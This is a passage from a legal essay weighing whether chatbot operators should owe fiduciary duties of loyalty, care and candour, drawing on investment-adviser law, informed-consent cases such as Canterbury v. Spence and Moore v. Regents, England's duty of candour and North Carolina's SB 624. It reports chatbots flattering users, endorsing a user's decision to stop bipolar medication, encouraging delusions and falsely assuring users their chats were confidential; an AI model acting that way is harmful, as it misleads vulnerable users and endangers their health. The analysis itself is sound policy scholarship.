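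A chatbot with memory can do that. In May 2026, OpenAI began letting some American subscribers connect their bank and investment accounts to ChatGPT, which then offers "personalized financial guidance", according to Quartz (2026). ChatGPT can also store what users say about their savings goals, debts and planned purchases. If it uses this information to tell someone to sell a particular fund, no other user receives the same reply, so the reply seems unlikely to count as a publication of general circulation. The question is harder when a chatbot knows nothing about the user and answers a general question about a company's shares, as a newsletter might.

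Stradley Ronon's *ChatGPT Is My Investment Adviser* discusses whether the publisher's exclusion and the First Amendment might protect developers, and whether a chatbot resembles the calculating tools that have in the past fallen outside the definition of an adviser. A chatbot is like a calculator when it adds up a month's spending, but much less so when it recommends selling an investment.

By the same reasoning, a companion chatbot that remembers a user's diagnosis, her quarrel with her sister and what frightened her last week gives highly personalized advice. The Act still would not apply, because it covers only advice about securities, but the personalization removes one reason for treating the operator as a publisher.

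### Robo-advisers and the rule the SEC withdrew

The SEC already applies the full fiduciary duty to robo-advisers, which are automated services that recommend or manage investments, often with little or no human contact. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *AI for IAs* (2024), the SEC staff's 2017 guidance focused on how these firms explain themselves to clients, whether they collect enough information to give suitable advice, and how they organize compliance. The firm owes the duty, and using an algorithm does not weaken it. But a robo-adviser usually asks clients set questions and selects from a limited range of portfolios, so examiners can check its advice more easily than an open-ended conversation.

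In 2021 the SEC asked for comments on "digital engagement practices", meaning the prompts, game-like features and other techniques that firms use to influence investors online. Two years later it proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in predictive data analytics, a term broad enough to include many AI systems that guide or predict investors' behavior. If such a conflict put a firm's interests ahead of investors', the firm would have had to eliminate it or neutralize its effect, not just disclose it. This proposal came closer than anything else the SEC has put forward to dealing with a model trained to keep its users engaged, but the agency withdrew it in June 2025.

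Proskauer's *SEC Division of Investment Management Director Brian Daly Signals Innovation Forward Agenda* reports that Daly, who heads the SEC division responsible for advisers, asked in December 2025 whether an AI agent's output would be investment advice or marketing, and whether an AI system might itself have to register. These questions were still unresolved when he spoke again in February 2026, according to Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026).

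They became more pressing when brokerage platforms began letting customers connect outside AI agents that trade for them. Some platforms stated that they did not supervise or audit the agents. In June 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of the House of Representatives asked the SEC when the developer of such an agent would have to register, and whether it would owe users fiduciary duties. They also urged the agency to return to the issues in its 2023 proposal. In October, The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026) reported that the division's director had told advisers not to wait for guidance on AI. Human advisers who use chatbots therefore remain bound by the existing duty, but it is uncertain whether a company that offers a chatbot directly to the public owes that duty, even when the chatbot gives financial advice.

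### Weak points in the analogy

Most advisers have to register with the SEC or a state, and companion chatbot operators do not, but the fiduciary duty does not depend on registration. Even exempt advisers owe it because of the kind of business they run. Congress defined that business in the Investment Advisers Act, after leading advisers had testified that their clients placed "trust and confidence" in them. The Act has no such definition for companionship or emotional support, so a legislature would have to write one, or a court would have to find a fiduciary relationship on the facts of a particular case.

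Payment raises a similar difficulty, because the Act applies to people who give advice "for compensation" and many people use chatbots free of charge. That may not matter if advertisers pay instead. In *Ridgely v. Keene*, a 1909 New York case that Goldberg discussed, someone paid the publisher of an investment newsletter to steer its readers toward a particular share. The court called this "a palpable fraud" and held that the publisher's honest belief in the advice was irrelevant. Subscribers to a companion app do pay the operator, but for companionship, so the operator could argue that any advice is incidental. That argument would be less convincing if the operator promoted the app as a source of support in difficult times.

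The most serious weakness is that the duty targets conflicts of interest more than the truth of each statement. The SEC never had to prove that the Capital Gains report contained an error. The injunction it sought would have required the adviser to tell subscribers why the advice might be biased, leaving them to judge whether it was wrong. In the medication example, a duty of loyalty modeled on the adviser's would require the operator to disclose its test results and its financial interest in the chatbot agreeing with users. Those disclosures concern the service, but the woman needs to know that stopping the medication can bring on a relapse.

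The duty of care comes closer, since it would require the operator to consider what the user has said about her illness and to base its advice on sound information. But the duty concerns how the adviser reached the advice, so an adviser who investigates properly and turns out to be wrong has not breached it. It also depends on knowing the client's objectives. An investor can say that she wants to retire at 65 with little risk, but someone who talks to a companion chatbot every night may want comfort at one moment and the truth at another, and may never say which.

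The Act also gives clients far weaker remedies than it gives the SEC. The SEC can act before anyone has lost money, and courts have held that simple negligence is enough to violate the clause at issue in *Capital Gains*. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Sripetch v. SEC* that the agency can recover a wrongdoer's profits without identifying victims who lost money, according to Armstrong Teasdale's *Setting the Tone*. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Court allowed clients to cancel an unlawful advisory contract and recover their fees, but not to sue for damages. Under a chatbot law with the same remedies, a regulator could force the operator to publish its test results, but a user who relapsed could only cancel her subscription and recover her fees.

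## Doctors and therapists: the cases of Canterbury v. Spence and Moore v. Regents

Medical law comes closer than investment law to what the woman in the medication example needed. A doctor must tell patients about risks to their health even when the doctor has no conflict of interest, and a patient who suffers because the doctor kept quiet can sue for damages. The leading American case on disclosing risks is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990), the Supreme Court of California added that doctors must reveal interests of their own that might affect their judgment.

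### A 1% risk of paralysis

In December 1958 Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old clerk-typist at the FBI, developed severe pain between his shoulder blades. William Spence, a neurosurgeon, suspected a ruptured disc and recommended a laminectomy, an operation that removes part of a vertebra. Canterbury did not ask what it involved. His mother asked by telephone whether it was serious, and Spence replied that it was no more serious than any other operation. The day after the surgery Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. He still needed crutches when his case came to trial in 1968.

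Spence testified that about 1% of laminectomies lead to paralysis, even without a fall. He thought it was bad practice to tell patients this, because they might refuse surgery they needed or become upset enough to spoil its results. The trial judge ruled for Spence without letting the jury decide, and the D.C. Circuit ordered a new trial.

Judge Spottswood Robinson's opinion starts from an adult's right to decide what happens to her own body. She can use that right only if she knows the options and their risks, and usually only the doctor can tell her. Most courts at the time required doctors to disclose whatever other doctors customarily disclosed. Robinson rejected that standard because it let the profession decide how much patients could know. Under *Canterbury*, a doctor must disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider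 significant when deciding on the treatment. The doctor must judge that position from what he knows, or should know, about the patient. Even a very small chance of death or serious disability may be material. The doctor must also describe the alternatives and what is likely to happen without treatment, but need not mention dangers that everyone knows about or that the patient has already discovered.

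In 1988 Louisiana's Supreme Court, in *Hondroulis v. Schuhmacher*, called *Canterbury* the most frequently cited case on informed consent, but states remain divided between its test and the older one based on custom. The choice would matter a great deal for chatbots, because if courts judged operators by industry custom, companies whose products all flattered their users would have set their own standard.

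A patient who sues must prove that the undisclosed harm occurred and that a prudent person, properly informed, would have refused the treatment. In the Ninth Circuit's *Hutchinson v. United States* (1988), an asthma patient took the steroid prednisone without being told that it could destroy bone. The trial judge thought a reasonable person would have taken it anyway, since asthma patients commonly did. The appeals court disagreed because doctors rarely warned those patients of the risk either. If an operator pointed out that millions of people happily use its chatbot, that would likewise be weak evidence of what they would do if they knew how often it endorsed their mistakes.

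### Patients who refuse treatment

Canterbury agreed to an operation, but the woman in the medication example had given up a treatment. In *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), the Supreme Court of California considered the case of a patient who had refused a test. Rena Truman saw her family doctor, Claude Thomas, often between 1964 and 1969 and talked over personal problems with him. He never gave her a pap smear, the routine test for cervical cancer, and she died of that cancer at 30. Thomas testified that he had repeatedly told her to have the test, but that she had cited the cost or said she didn't feel like it. "We are not enforcers, we are advisors," he told the court. He also testified that he had not specifically explained the danger of going without the test.

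The jury cleared Thomas, but the Supreme Court of California reversed the verdict 4–3. It held that the trial judge should have told the jury that a doctor must disclose the material risks of refusing a recommended test. Thomas argued that patients who reject advice should ask about the consequences themselves, but the majority replied that they know no more about medicine than patients who accept it.

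A doctor who had prescribed the woman's medication and heard that she had stopped taking it would therefore have had to tell her about the risk of relapse. Her chatbot did worse than Thomas, who at least recommended the right thing. But Thomas had been Truman's doctor for six years and had offered the test himself, while the chatbot's operator had not prescribed anything.

The dissenting judges in *Truman* feared that doctors would spend most of their day explaining tests to healthy people. That objection is weaker against software, which can add an explanation in almost no time. But users who see a medical warning in every reply will probably stop reading the warnings.

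### When a doctor may withhold the truth

*Canterbury* recognizes two exceptions to the duty to disclose. In an emergency, a doctor may treat a patient who cannot consent if waiting would do more harm than the treatment could. Under the therapeutic privilege, a doctor may withhold information that would itself harm the patient, for example by leaving her too distraught to make a rational decision.

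Robinson kept the privilege narrow so that it would not "devour the disclosure rule itself". A doctor cannot stay silent merely because the truth might lead a patient to refuse treatment the doctor thinks is needed. The doctor must have a sound medical reason to expect a dangerous reaction from that particular patient, and must produce evidence of this. Even then, the doctor may have to tell a close relative. Spence's explanation did not meet this standard, because nothing suggested that Canterbury was emotionally fragile, and Spence could have told Canterbury's mother.

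Later writers have argued for an even narrower privilege. LSU Law's *Law and the Physician* (1993) advises doctors who believe the truth would significantly harm a patient to consider asking a court whether the patient needs a guardian. Some Canadian judges have held that the privilege is not part of their common law, according to Hadskis's *A Critique of Canadian Jurisprudence on the Therapeutic Privilege Exception* (2018). Hadskis would allow it only as a last resort, when disclosure would be significantly likely to cause substantial and prolonged harm.

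The reasoning in *Canterbury* would usually defeat an operator's defense that it has its chatbot avoid hard truths out of kindness to vulnerable users. A policy of agreeing with everyone who sounds emotional involves no medical judgment about any of them. Fear that users would leave if they heard the truth is a worse excuse than Spence's, which was based on concern for his patients' health. The privilege also covers only silence, so it would not have allowed a doctor to tell the woman that she was right to stop.

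### The doctor who patented his patient's cells

John Moore learned in 1976 that he had hairy-cell leukemia. David Golde, his doctor at the UCLA Medical Center, recommended removing his spleen and arranged beforehand to keep parts of it for research. For the next seven years Moore traveled from Seattle to give samples of blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm, because Golde told him the visits were necessary for his health. Golde meanwhile developed a cell line from Moore's blood, which the university patented. A biotechnology company gave Golde rights to 75,000 shares and agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000 over three years. When Moore asked whether his cells had any commercial value, he was assured they had none.

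These are Moore's allegations, which the court assumed to be true because it was deciding only whether his suit could go ahead. It held that a doctor who seeks consent to a procedure must disclose personal interests, "whether research or economic", that are unrelated to the patient's health and may affect the doctor's judgment. This duty applied even if Moore needed the operation anyway. As in *Capital Gains*, the court worried that an adviser might be influenced without noticing it. It conceded that disclosure could distract patients from their medical needs, but left that for patients to judge. The court rejected Moore's separate claim that he still owned the cells, partly because accepting it could have exposed innocent researchers to lawsuits.

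### Comparing Golde's interest with an operator's

Golde profited from continued access to one patient, and he kept that access by giving medical reasons for the visits. An operator whose chatbot keeps subscribers by agreeing with them also has an interest that could affect the chatbot's advice, and a reasonable user would probably want to know about it.

The resemblance is even closer when the operator wants the conversations themselves. According to *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a psychiatry journal, reporters found chatbots from Character.AI and Meta assuring users that their chats were confidential. The companies' privacy policies let them use those chats for training, new products and marketing. A user who asked about this and was falsely reassured would be in much the same position as Moore.

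The interest in renewals is a weaker match because users already know that a subscription business wants to keep its customers, just as patients know that doctors charge for appointments. But users cannot see whether this interest has changed the chatbot's answers, so an operator following *Moore* would need to disclose its test results as well as its business model. It is also less clear when the operator should disclose them. Golde had to disclose his interest before Moore consented to surgery, but a chatbot user makes no such formal decision, except perhaps when she signs up.

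The court's treatment of the other defendants could give operators a stronger defense. The university's governing board, the Regents, ran the hospital and owned the patent. A researcher and two companies had also worked on or paid for the cell line. None of them was a physician, so none owed Moore a fiduciary duty or had to obtain his informed consent. They could be liable for those wrongs only through Golde, as an employer can be liable for an employee's wrongs. A companion app has nobody in Golde's position. The chatbot is not a person and owes no duty, so it cannot commit a breach that would make the operator liable in that way. A court would have to hold that the operator itself owed the duty, and *Moore* provides no basis for that.

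### Honesty and timing in therapy

The American Psychological Association's 2017 ethics code also forbids psychologists to make knowingly false or deceptive public statements about their work, and requires them to explain early on what therapy will involve, what it costs and when they may break confidentiality. Its broader principle of integrity calls for accuracy and honesty, but this is an unenforced aspiration and allows for rare cases in which deception might be justified. The code does not require therapists to volunteer every unwelcome truth. Therapists must also end treatment when the client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit or is being harmed. Like companion apps, therapists who charge by the session have a financial reason to keep clients, and this rule limits how far the therapists can act on it.

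Therapists often delay hard truths for good reasons. A therapist may suspect at the first session that a client's drinking drove his wife away, but wait several weeks to raise it because a client who feels attacked may not come back. The delay is meant to serve the treatment, and the therapist still expects to raise the subject. But waiting would be indefensible if the client were about to drive home drunk.

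An operator also wants people to come back, so a chatbot's tactful silence on one occasion could reflect good clinical practice or a commercial motive. An examiner would learn more by checking whether the chatbot ever raised the difficult subject over several weeks of conversation. But if a user has stopped taking bipolar medication, the chatbot can't wait long, whatever its reason for silence, because the user may already be becoming manic.

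Supportive therapy is a recognized treatment that helps people cope and keep their self-esteem during a hard period. The therapist encourages the client and takes her feelings seriously, but does not have to accept her conclusions. A supportive therapist might tell the woman in the example that it must be a relief to feel so well, that feeling wonderful after stopping the medication can be an early sign of mania, and that she should call her prescriber today. That reply is as warm as the chatbot's, and "always on your side" could describe either one, but the therapist's reply also tells her what she needs to know.

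The psychiatry editorial lists cases in which chatbots encouraged delusions or gave weight-loss advice to someone with an eating disorder. It argues that a licensed professional who gave similar advice would probably breach a duty to the patient and risk a malpractice suit.

Lawyers have a more explicit rule. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 2.1, which most states have adopted in some form, requires a lawyer to use independent judgment and give "candid advice". The official comments add that a lawyer should not hold back advice because the client will dislike it. Lawyers can normally wait to be asked, but they may have to speak up if a client plans something that is related to their work for that client and likely to have serious legal consequences. The rule comes close to banning sycophancy, but it protects only people who have a lawyer.

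### England's duty to tell patients after harm

All these duties require someone to recognize the important fact during the conversation. England has added a duty that begins later, when a health provider learns that something has gone wrong. This duty, set out in Regulation 20 of the Health and Social Care Act 2008 (Regulated Activities) Regulations 2014, followed an inquiry into neglect at hospitals in Mid Staffordshire. It applies to organizations that provide care, whereas the duty in *Moore* fell on the individual doctor.

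The duty covers unintended or unexpected incidents during care that, in a health professional's reasonable opinion, appear to have caused death or serious harm, including prolonged psychological harm. For National Health Service bodies it also covers incidents that could still cause such harm. As soon as reasonably practicable, the provider must:

- tell the patient, or someone acting for the patient, in person;
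- give a true account of everything it knows about the incident;
- explain what further inquiries it will make;
- apologize, and offer reasonable support;
- confirm all this in writing and keep a record.

Failing to notify the patient is a criminal offense punishable by a fine of up to £2,500. Under English law, an apology is not in itself an admission of negligence.

A similar duty for chatbot operators would avoid some of the problems with regulating each reply. Nobody would have to list in advance every fact a chatbot should volunteer. A court would not have to decide what the software "knew", because the duty would begin when people at the company learned of the dangerous advice. OpenAI's public account of the GPT-4o update would not have satisfied such a duty, since the English rule requires a message to each person affected. For the woman in the example, that message might still arrive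 in time, because a relapse can take weeks to develop.

An operator would have difficulty identifying the people who received dangerous advice. Suppose a faulty update produces ten million conversations before the operator withdraws it, and 10,000 of them contain dangerous medical advice. The operator searches them with a program that catches 90% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The program would flag about 109,000 conversations, of which 9,000, or roughly one in twelve, would be dangerous. Someone would then have to read the flagged conversations, which are private and often intimate, or the operator would have to send alarming messages to about 100,000 people who received no dangerous advice. The program would also miss 1,000 dangerous conversations. These numbers are invented, but any search for a rare event has the same difficulty.

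The operator would also rarely know whether anyone had come to harm. A hospital can examine its patient, but a chatbot operator often can't tell whether a user who stops writing is ill or has lost interest. The duty would therefore have to cover advice that could cause serious harm, as it does for National Health Service bodies. Companies would also need a duty to look for failures, because otherwise they could avoid sending notices by never checking their logs.

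### The Hillsborough Law

Parliament has been considering a wider duty of candour for public bodies in the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, known as the Hillsborough Law after the 1989 stadium crush that killed 97 Liverpool football fans. Police covered up their mistakes and blamed the supporters (Lawless, 2026, *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*). The House of Commons approved the bill unanimously on July 14, 2026, after a dispute about how it would apply to the intelligence services. It went to the House of Lords two days later, and PoliticsHome still described it as a bill on October 29 (*The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinsed enough*, 2026).

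The bill would require public authorities and officials to "act with candour, transparency and frankness" (quoted in Markson, 2026, *Duty of candour*) and would make it an offense to mislead the public. Tees Law's *The “Hillsborough Law” and the extension of the statutory duty of candour* explains that the duty applies to their dealings with inquiries, inquests and investigations. *A New Chapter for Governmental Candour?* (Somers-Joce, 2025) reports that, under the version introduced in 2025, an intentional or reckless breach could bring up to two years in prison.

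An ordinary companion app would fall outside the bill. Keoghs' *Public Office (Accountability) Bill moves through Parliament* (2026) notes that the bill could affect some private organizations that carry out public functions, so a company running a chatbot for a public health service would have more reason to study it. The bill could also be a model for a narrower duty that operators would owe to investigators instead of users. Under that duty, if a user died, the operator would have to give the coroner its test results and the relevant conversations without waiting to be asked for them.

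### What brings these duties into force

A doctor's duty to disclose normally begins when the doctor undertakes to advise or treat someone, and a therapist's when therapy starts. Chatbot operators generally deny doing either. Law professor Nita Farahany, quoted by Daniel Solove on TeachPrivacy, says, "Your doctor has a fiduciary duty to you. ChatGPT doesn't." But Solove adds that OpenAI and Anthropic now offer features that analyze a person's medical records and give personalized advice. The more a product does this, the less convincingly its operator can deny that it has undertaken to give health advice.

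A license identifies who must meet professional standards, and a board can revoke it even when no patient can prove an injury. A license can also determine whether a client's conversations are legally protected. In *Jaffee v. Redmond*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a police officer who had shot a man did not have to reveal what she had told her counselor, a licensed clinical social worker. According to the psychiatry editorial, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in 2025 that conversations with ChatGPT have no such protection. A chatbot's operator has no professional license to lose, but claiming to have one or practicing without one can break other laws.

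*Canterbury* offers an argument for extending the duty. Robinson based the duty on the patient's ignorance, trust and near-total dependence on the doctor for information, and wrote that the same legal principles apply to "others in comparable situations". Some chatbot users are in a comparable situation, particularly those who have told nobody else about their distress. But a user can usually ask a pharmacist or search the web, and the chatbot's operator has not proposed surgery.

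California's highest court has been reluctant to create new legal duties even for human counselors. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who killed himself sued the church whose pastors had counseled him. The court refused to require counselors who were not therapists to refer suicidal people to professionals. Two years later, in *Moore*, it cited *Nally* as a reason to hesitate before creating new duties that involve complex policy choices, which it thought legislatures were better placed to make.

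## North Carolina's duty of loyalty bill and the case for treating chatbot companies as fiduciaries

In March 2025, State Senator Jim Burgin asked North Carolina's legislature to create the kind of duty that California's judges had hesitated to invent. The North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Chatbots* (2025), or Senate Bill 624 (SB 624), would give chatbot companies a duty of loyalty to their users. Some scholars think courts could impose a similar duty without a statute by applying old rules about relationships of trust to chatbots. Either duty would help the woman in the medication example only if loyalty included telling her the truth, and SB 624 contains little about that.

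### The clauses of Senate Bill 624

The duty falls on any "covered platform". This means a provider of chatbots to people in North Carolina that has earned more than $100,000 in one of the last three years, or has had more than 5,000 monthly users in the United States for at least half of the past year. Government services are exempt, as are noncommercial ones for education or research. The bill protects every "trusting party", but users do not have to prove any trust. They qualify by giving the company personal information, even involuntarily. The bill would therefore cover ChatGPT as well as Replika.

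The bill's general rule bars a platform from processing data or designing chatbots "in ways that significantly conflict with trusting parties' best interests". The bill defines best interests as those affected when a user entrusts a platform with "data, labor, or attention". This definition establishes which interests count, but not what would serve them. The rule applies whether or not the company gained anything, so it goes further than the usual duty of loyalty, which concerns the fiduciary's own conflicts of interest.

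Seven narrower duties follow. Three of them govern how a platform collects personal information, uses it to personalize content and shares it with others. The remaining four bear more directly on conversations:

- In emergencies, when users say they intend to harm themselves or others, the platform must have reasonably effective systems to detect this and respond, and must put users' safety above its other interests.
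- A platform whose chatbot offers companionship, emotional support or long humanlike conversations must try to detect and prevent emotional dependence, even at the cost of engagement.
- The platform must identify the chatbot as artificial when that is not clearly apparent, and must not mislead users about its nonhuman nature.
- The platform must not design chatbots to influence users toward "particular results" that are against their best interests.

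Only the rule on identity deals expressly with truthfulness. A related clause requires a notice at the start of every session that the chatbot is not human, cannot feel love and has no preferences, and users must click to confirm that they understand. The loyalty provisions do not expressly forbid false statements about medicine or require a company to disclose its financial interests.

The woman in the medication example would have to rely on the general rule or the rule on influence, because she had not said she would harm anyone and she knew she was talking to software. She could argue that a company that keeps a model it knows is too agreeable has chosen a design that conflicts with her interests. The operator would reply that it wanted her to renew her subscription, not to stop taking her medication, so it was not steering her toward that "particular result". The influence clause does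 not make clear whether the operator's purpose matters.

The bill's privacy rules could also make it harder for platforms to monitor users' safety. They require platforms to remove identifying details from conversations before storing or analyzing them. But a company can hardly notice that a user is becoming dependent, or that her mood has changed over three weeks, without linking her conversations. A legislature that wanted both privacy and safety monitoring would have to say when that monitoring may use identifiable records.

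A separate part of SB 624 comes closer to requiring accuracy. A company would need a state license for a chatbot that "deals substantially with health information", which includes information about prescribed medication. Licensees would have to demonstrate effectiveness in peer-reviewed controlled trials, compare the chatbot with human experts and disclose its limitations. Even Therabot might need another study, since its trial compared users with people on a waiting list. The operator of a companion app would probably argue that it doesn't need a license because the app provides company and deals with health only occasionally.

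The state attorney general could sue to stop violations of the loyalty duty and recover money for residents. Users who suffered an injury could also sue within two years of discovering the violation. They would receive the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. The bill doesn't say what counts as one violation. For a user who received 200 flattering replies, the minimum award would be $200,000 if a court counted each reply, but $1,000 if it counted the chatbot's design as a single violation.

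### What became of the bill and its relatives

SB 624 went to the Senate's rules committee the day after Burgin filed it (LegiPlex, *North Carolina Senate Bill S624*) and was still there a year later (Wake Forest Law Review, *Paging Dr. Chatbot*, 2026). Burgin then filed a nearly identical bill, SB 963, which went to the same committee in May 2026 (North Carolina General Assembly, *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy*, 2026).

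A month later, Sydney Batch, the Senate's Democratic leader, brought the duty to the Senate floor by copying it into the North Carolina General Assembly's *Amendment House Bill 301* (2026), a proposed change to a separate bill on children's use of social media. The Senate set the amendment aside by 28 votes to 20, with every Republican present against it and every Democrat for it. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Senate Roll Call Vote Transcript for Roll Call #572* (2026) shows that Burgin, a Republican, voted to set the amendment aside, although he had written most of its text. But the amendment also dealt with paid influencers, advertisements made with AI and sexual images of minors, so the vote is weak evidence of what senators thought of the duty of loyalty. According to Kingdollar's *NC ban on ‘addictive’ social media for children under 14* (2026), Republicans signaled that they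 might consider the amendment's ideas later.

Virginia's Senate considered a loyalty duty and dropped it within a month. The January 2026 version of the Virginia General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Chatbots and Minors Act* (2026), or SB 796, would have required operators of widely used chatbots to ensure that the chatbot "maintains a duty of loyalty to the user". A substitute text offered to a Virginia General Assembly committee on February 11 sensibly placed the duty on the company instead. It defined disloyalty as putting the company's interests "in material conflict with the interests of the user to the user's detriment", and banned features designed to favor engagement or revenue over users' well-being. That wording addresses sycophancy better than North Carolina's because it refers to the commercial motive.

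By February 17, the bill had become the Virginia General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Minors Act* (2026), which dropped the loyalty duty but kept rules on emotional dependence, false claims to be human and mental health crises. The Senate passed the bill, but the legislature held it over until 2027 and sent it to the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) for study. In August, JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026) recommended new legislation aimed at design features, with no general duty of loyalty. One of its options would require companies to provide "a default model with limited sycophancy", which addresses flattery more directly than anything in SB 624.

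Few other legislators have proposed a duty of loyalty. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker of state bills updated in May 2026, labels only SB 624 "Duty of Loyalty". In Congress, Senator Brian Schatz first introduced the Data Care Act in 2018. The bill, which did not pass, would have imposed duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on online services, but these duties concerned personal data.

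### Fiduciary relationships that courts find in the facts

Without a statute, a user would have to persuade a court that the facts of her case showed a fiduciary or "confidential" relationship. North Carolina's test requires "confidence reposed on one side, and resulting domination and influence on the other". The state's Supreme Court applied it in *Dalton v. Camp* (2001), in which a publisher sued a former employee who had set up a rival business and won one of the publisher's contracts. The court held that the employee had not been a fiduciary, because being trusted with responsibility, as employees ordinarily are, had not given him domination over his employer.

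The federal appeals court in Chicago reached the opposite result in *Burdett v. Miller* (1992). Miller, an accountant, had steered Burdett into bad investments. Accountants are not automatically fiduciaries, but Miller had built up her trust over years, presented himself as an investment expert, and knew that she followed his advice without questioning it. The court upheld the finding that he owed her a fiduciary duty.

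A companion app could look much like Miller to a user who has confided in it for a year and consults it before making decisions. Her conversation history might be better evidence of reliance than most clients of a human adviser could offer. Proving domination would be harder, because she can close the app and ask somebody else. The operator may also not know how much she trusts the app, whereas Miller knew. Since each case would depend on one person's history, a ruling for her would not establish what the company owed its other customers.

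Ethan Leib, a law professor, argued in *Friends as Fiduciaries* (2009) that close friends can owe each other fiduciary duties because they share confidences and become vulnerable to betrayal. He thought the idea could help courts in cases such as one friend exploiting another in a business deal. Lange draws on Leib because people reveal themselves to chatbots gradually, much as they do to new friends.

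The argument for a fiduciary duty is in one respect stronger for chatbots than for friends, because the user is the only one who confides and can be betrayed. But courts have generally required more than friendship to find a fiduciary duty, and no one at the company is even her friend. The company would argue that it sold her a simulation of friendship and that she knew it. She would have to answer that the company invited her trust, regardless of what she knew about the software.

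### Marks and Lange on how a product can create the duty

That answer resembles the theory in Marks's April 2026 article, *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*. Marks would have courts look at how a company markets and designs a system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how people actually rely on it. A chatbot's own words could therefore create the duty, but the company that offered it to the user would bear that duty. Marks would make both the existence of duties and who bears them depend on whether a company deliberately sells a product as a therapist or adviser, or users attribute to it an authority it never claimed.

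Marks lists duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality. Loyalty would forbid taking kickbacks and exploiting users' emotional reliance. Care would require competence suited to the system's purpose and actual abilities. Confidentiality would stop the company from selling or disclosing, without authorization, what users told it. The company's duties would cover only what the system had in practice undertaken, and the company would not become the user's doctor. Marks thinks courts can begin applying these duties now, without legislation.

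Erickson (2026) likewise argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that a company that designs a humanlike adviser should take on an adviser's responsibilities, but says that fiduciary duty "does not currently extend to conversational AI". Under Erickson's proposal, if payday lenders fund a chatbot's operator, the chatbot would have to disclose this when recommending small-business loans. Erickson presents fiduciary duty as a principle for designing chatbots as well as a possible rule of law.

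Lange argues that a company becomes a fiduciary by undertaking to act for the user, which it can do through the product's design. The four duties that follow include candor and good faith. A company whose app is built to express concern and invite confidences makes that undertaking every day, and the undertaking is stronger if the app remembers more and the company intends people to use it for longer. Lange writes about moral obligations and how companies should organize themselves to meet them, so a court would still have to decide whether the same facts create legal liability.

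Under Lange's duty of candor, a company must not let its chatbot promise a lasting relationship that the company may end, and it must explain important changes before making them. Lange cites a study of a companion app whose users posted about mental health roughly five times as often after an unannounced update.

The duty also affects individual replies. Lange argues that training a model for engagement breaches the duty of loyalty and that the resulting flattery breaches the duty of candor. A warning at sign-up would not fix this, because users forget it or assume it does not apply to the present conversation, so the chatbot itself must be candid.

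Good faith could complicate the remedy. Suppose a company decides that its users would be better off with a chatbot that argues with them, and announces the change in advance. Lange thinks this could still breach good faith, because people signed up for a different character and had not authorized the company to improve them. The company should consider leaving users a choice where possible. Changes that the law requires, or that protect people from abuse, are allowed if safety is the company's real reason. A company would therefore be in a safer position if it made the change to comply with a legal limit on sycophancy than if it acted on its own opinion that disagreement is good for people.

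Applied to single replies, SB 624 and the two theories would probably give these results:

| Reply | SB 624 | Marks | Lange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user she was right to stop her medication | Violation only if the design behind it significantly conflicts with users' best interests | Breach of care if the system should have been competent to answer; breach of loyalty if it exploits her reliance | Breach of candor if it is flattery; breach of loyalty if training for engagement produced it |
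| Comforts her but leaves out the risk of relapse | No specific rule | Possible breach of care, depending on what the app undertook | No clear breach of candor, which mostly covers facts about the service; the company must still look for harmful patterns |
| Promises to be there for her forever | No violation if she knows the chatbot is artificial | Breach of loyalty if the company exploits her attachment | Breach of candor if the company is not in a position to keep the promise |

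The second reply is the most troubling because it contains no false statement and could come from a company with no conflict of interest. Only a demanding duty of care would require the chatbot to mention relapse. A court that followed Marks might apply such a duty to an app sold for emotional support, but might not apply it to a general-purpose chatbot that was never presented as offering that support.

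### Balkin's proposal and Khan and Pozen's objections

The idea of a digital fiduciary began as a proposal about privacy. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the law professor Jack Balkin compared online companies with doctors and lawyers because they all collect sensitive information from people who cannot easily monitor how it is used. He argued that the companies, like those professionals, should not use the information against the people who provide it. But he thought most online companies should owe narrower duties than doctors, and he did not suggest that a social network must tell its users unwelcome truths.

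Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and the law professor David Pozen criticized the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They pointed out that directors of companies incorporated in Delaware, as many large technology firms are, already owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. They argued that directors cannot be loyal to both users and shareholders when the two groups want different things. Balkin answered in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors must pursue profit within the law, so obeying a law that required loyalty to users would not wrong the shareholders. Investment advisers can also have shareholders, and they still owe duties to their clients.

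Balkin's reply addresses the legal conflict but leaves a commercial one unresolved. If an agreeable model keeps more subscribers, a duty of loyalty would require the directors to give up the extra revenue, and a regulator would have to detect any failure to do so. Lange concedes that the conflict is harder to isolate in a chatbot than in financial advice. An adviser's commission is separate from the advice, but a company may train its model on the same engagement measure it profits from. Lange argues that a company that can neither remove the conflict nor prevent it from affecting the model must stop the conflicted activity.

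Khan and Pozen also found the duty vague, doubting that anyone could say what loyalty required of a company that made its money from targeted advertising. Fiduciary duties have always been broad, and courts have decided case by case what they require, but that works best when a relationship has an agreed purpose, such as treating an illness. Marks accepts much of this criticism of the original proposal, arguing that digital platforms lacked a defined purpose and that users had not really delegated anything to them. When a company markets its chatbot as a therapist or financial adviser, the relationship does have a defined purpose. Companionship is a weaker case, because people want different things from a companion, and a user may want both comfort and honesty when she can't have both.

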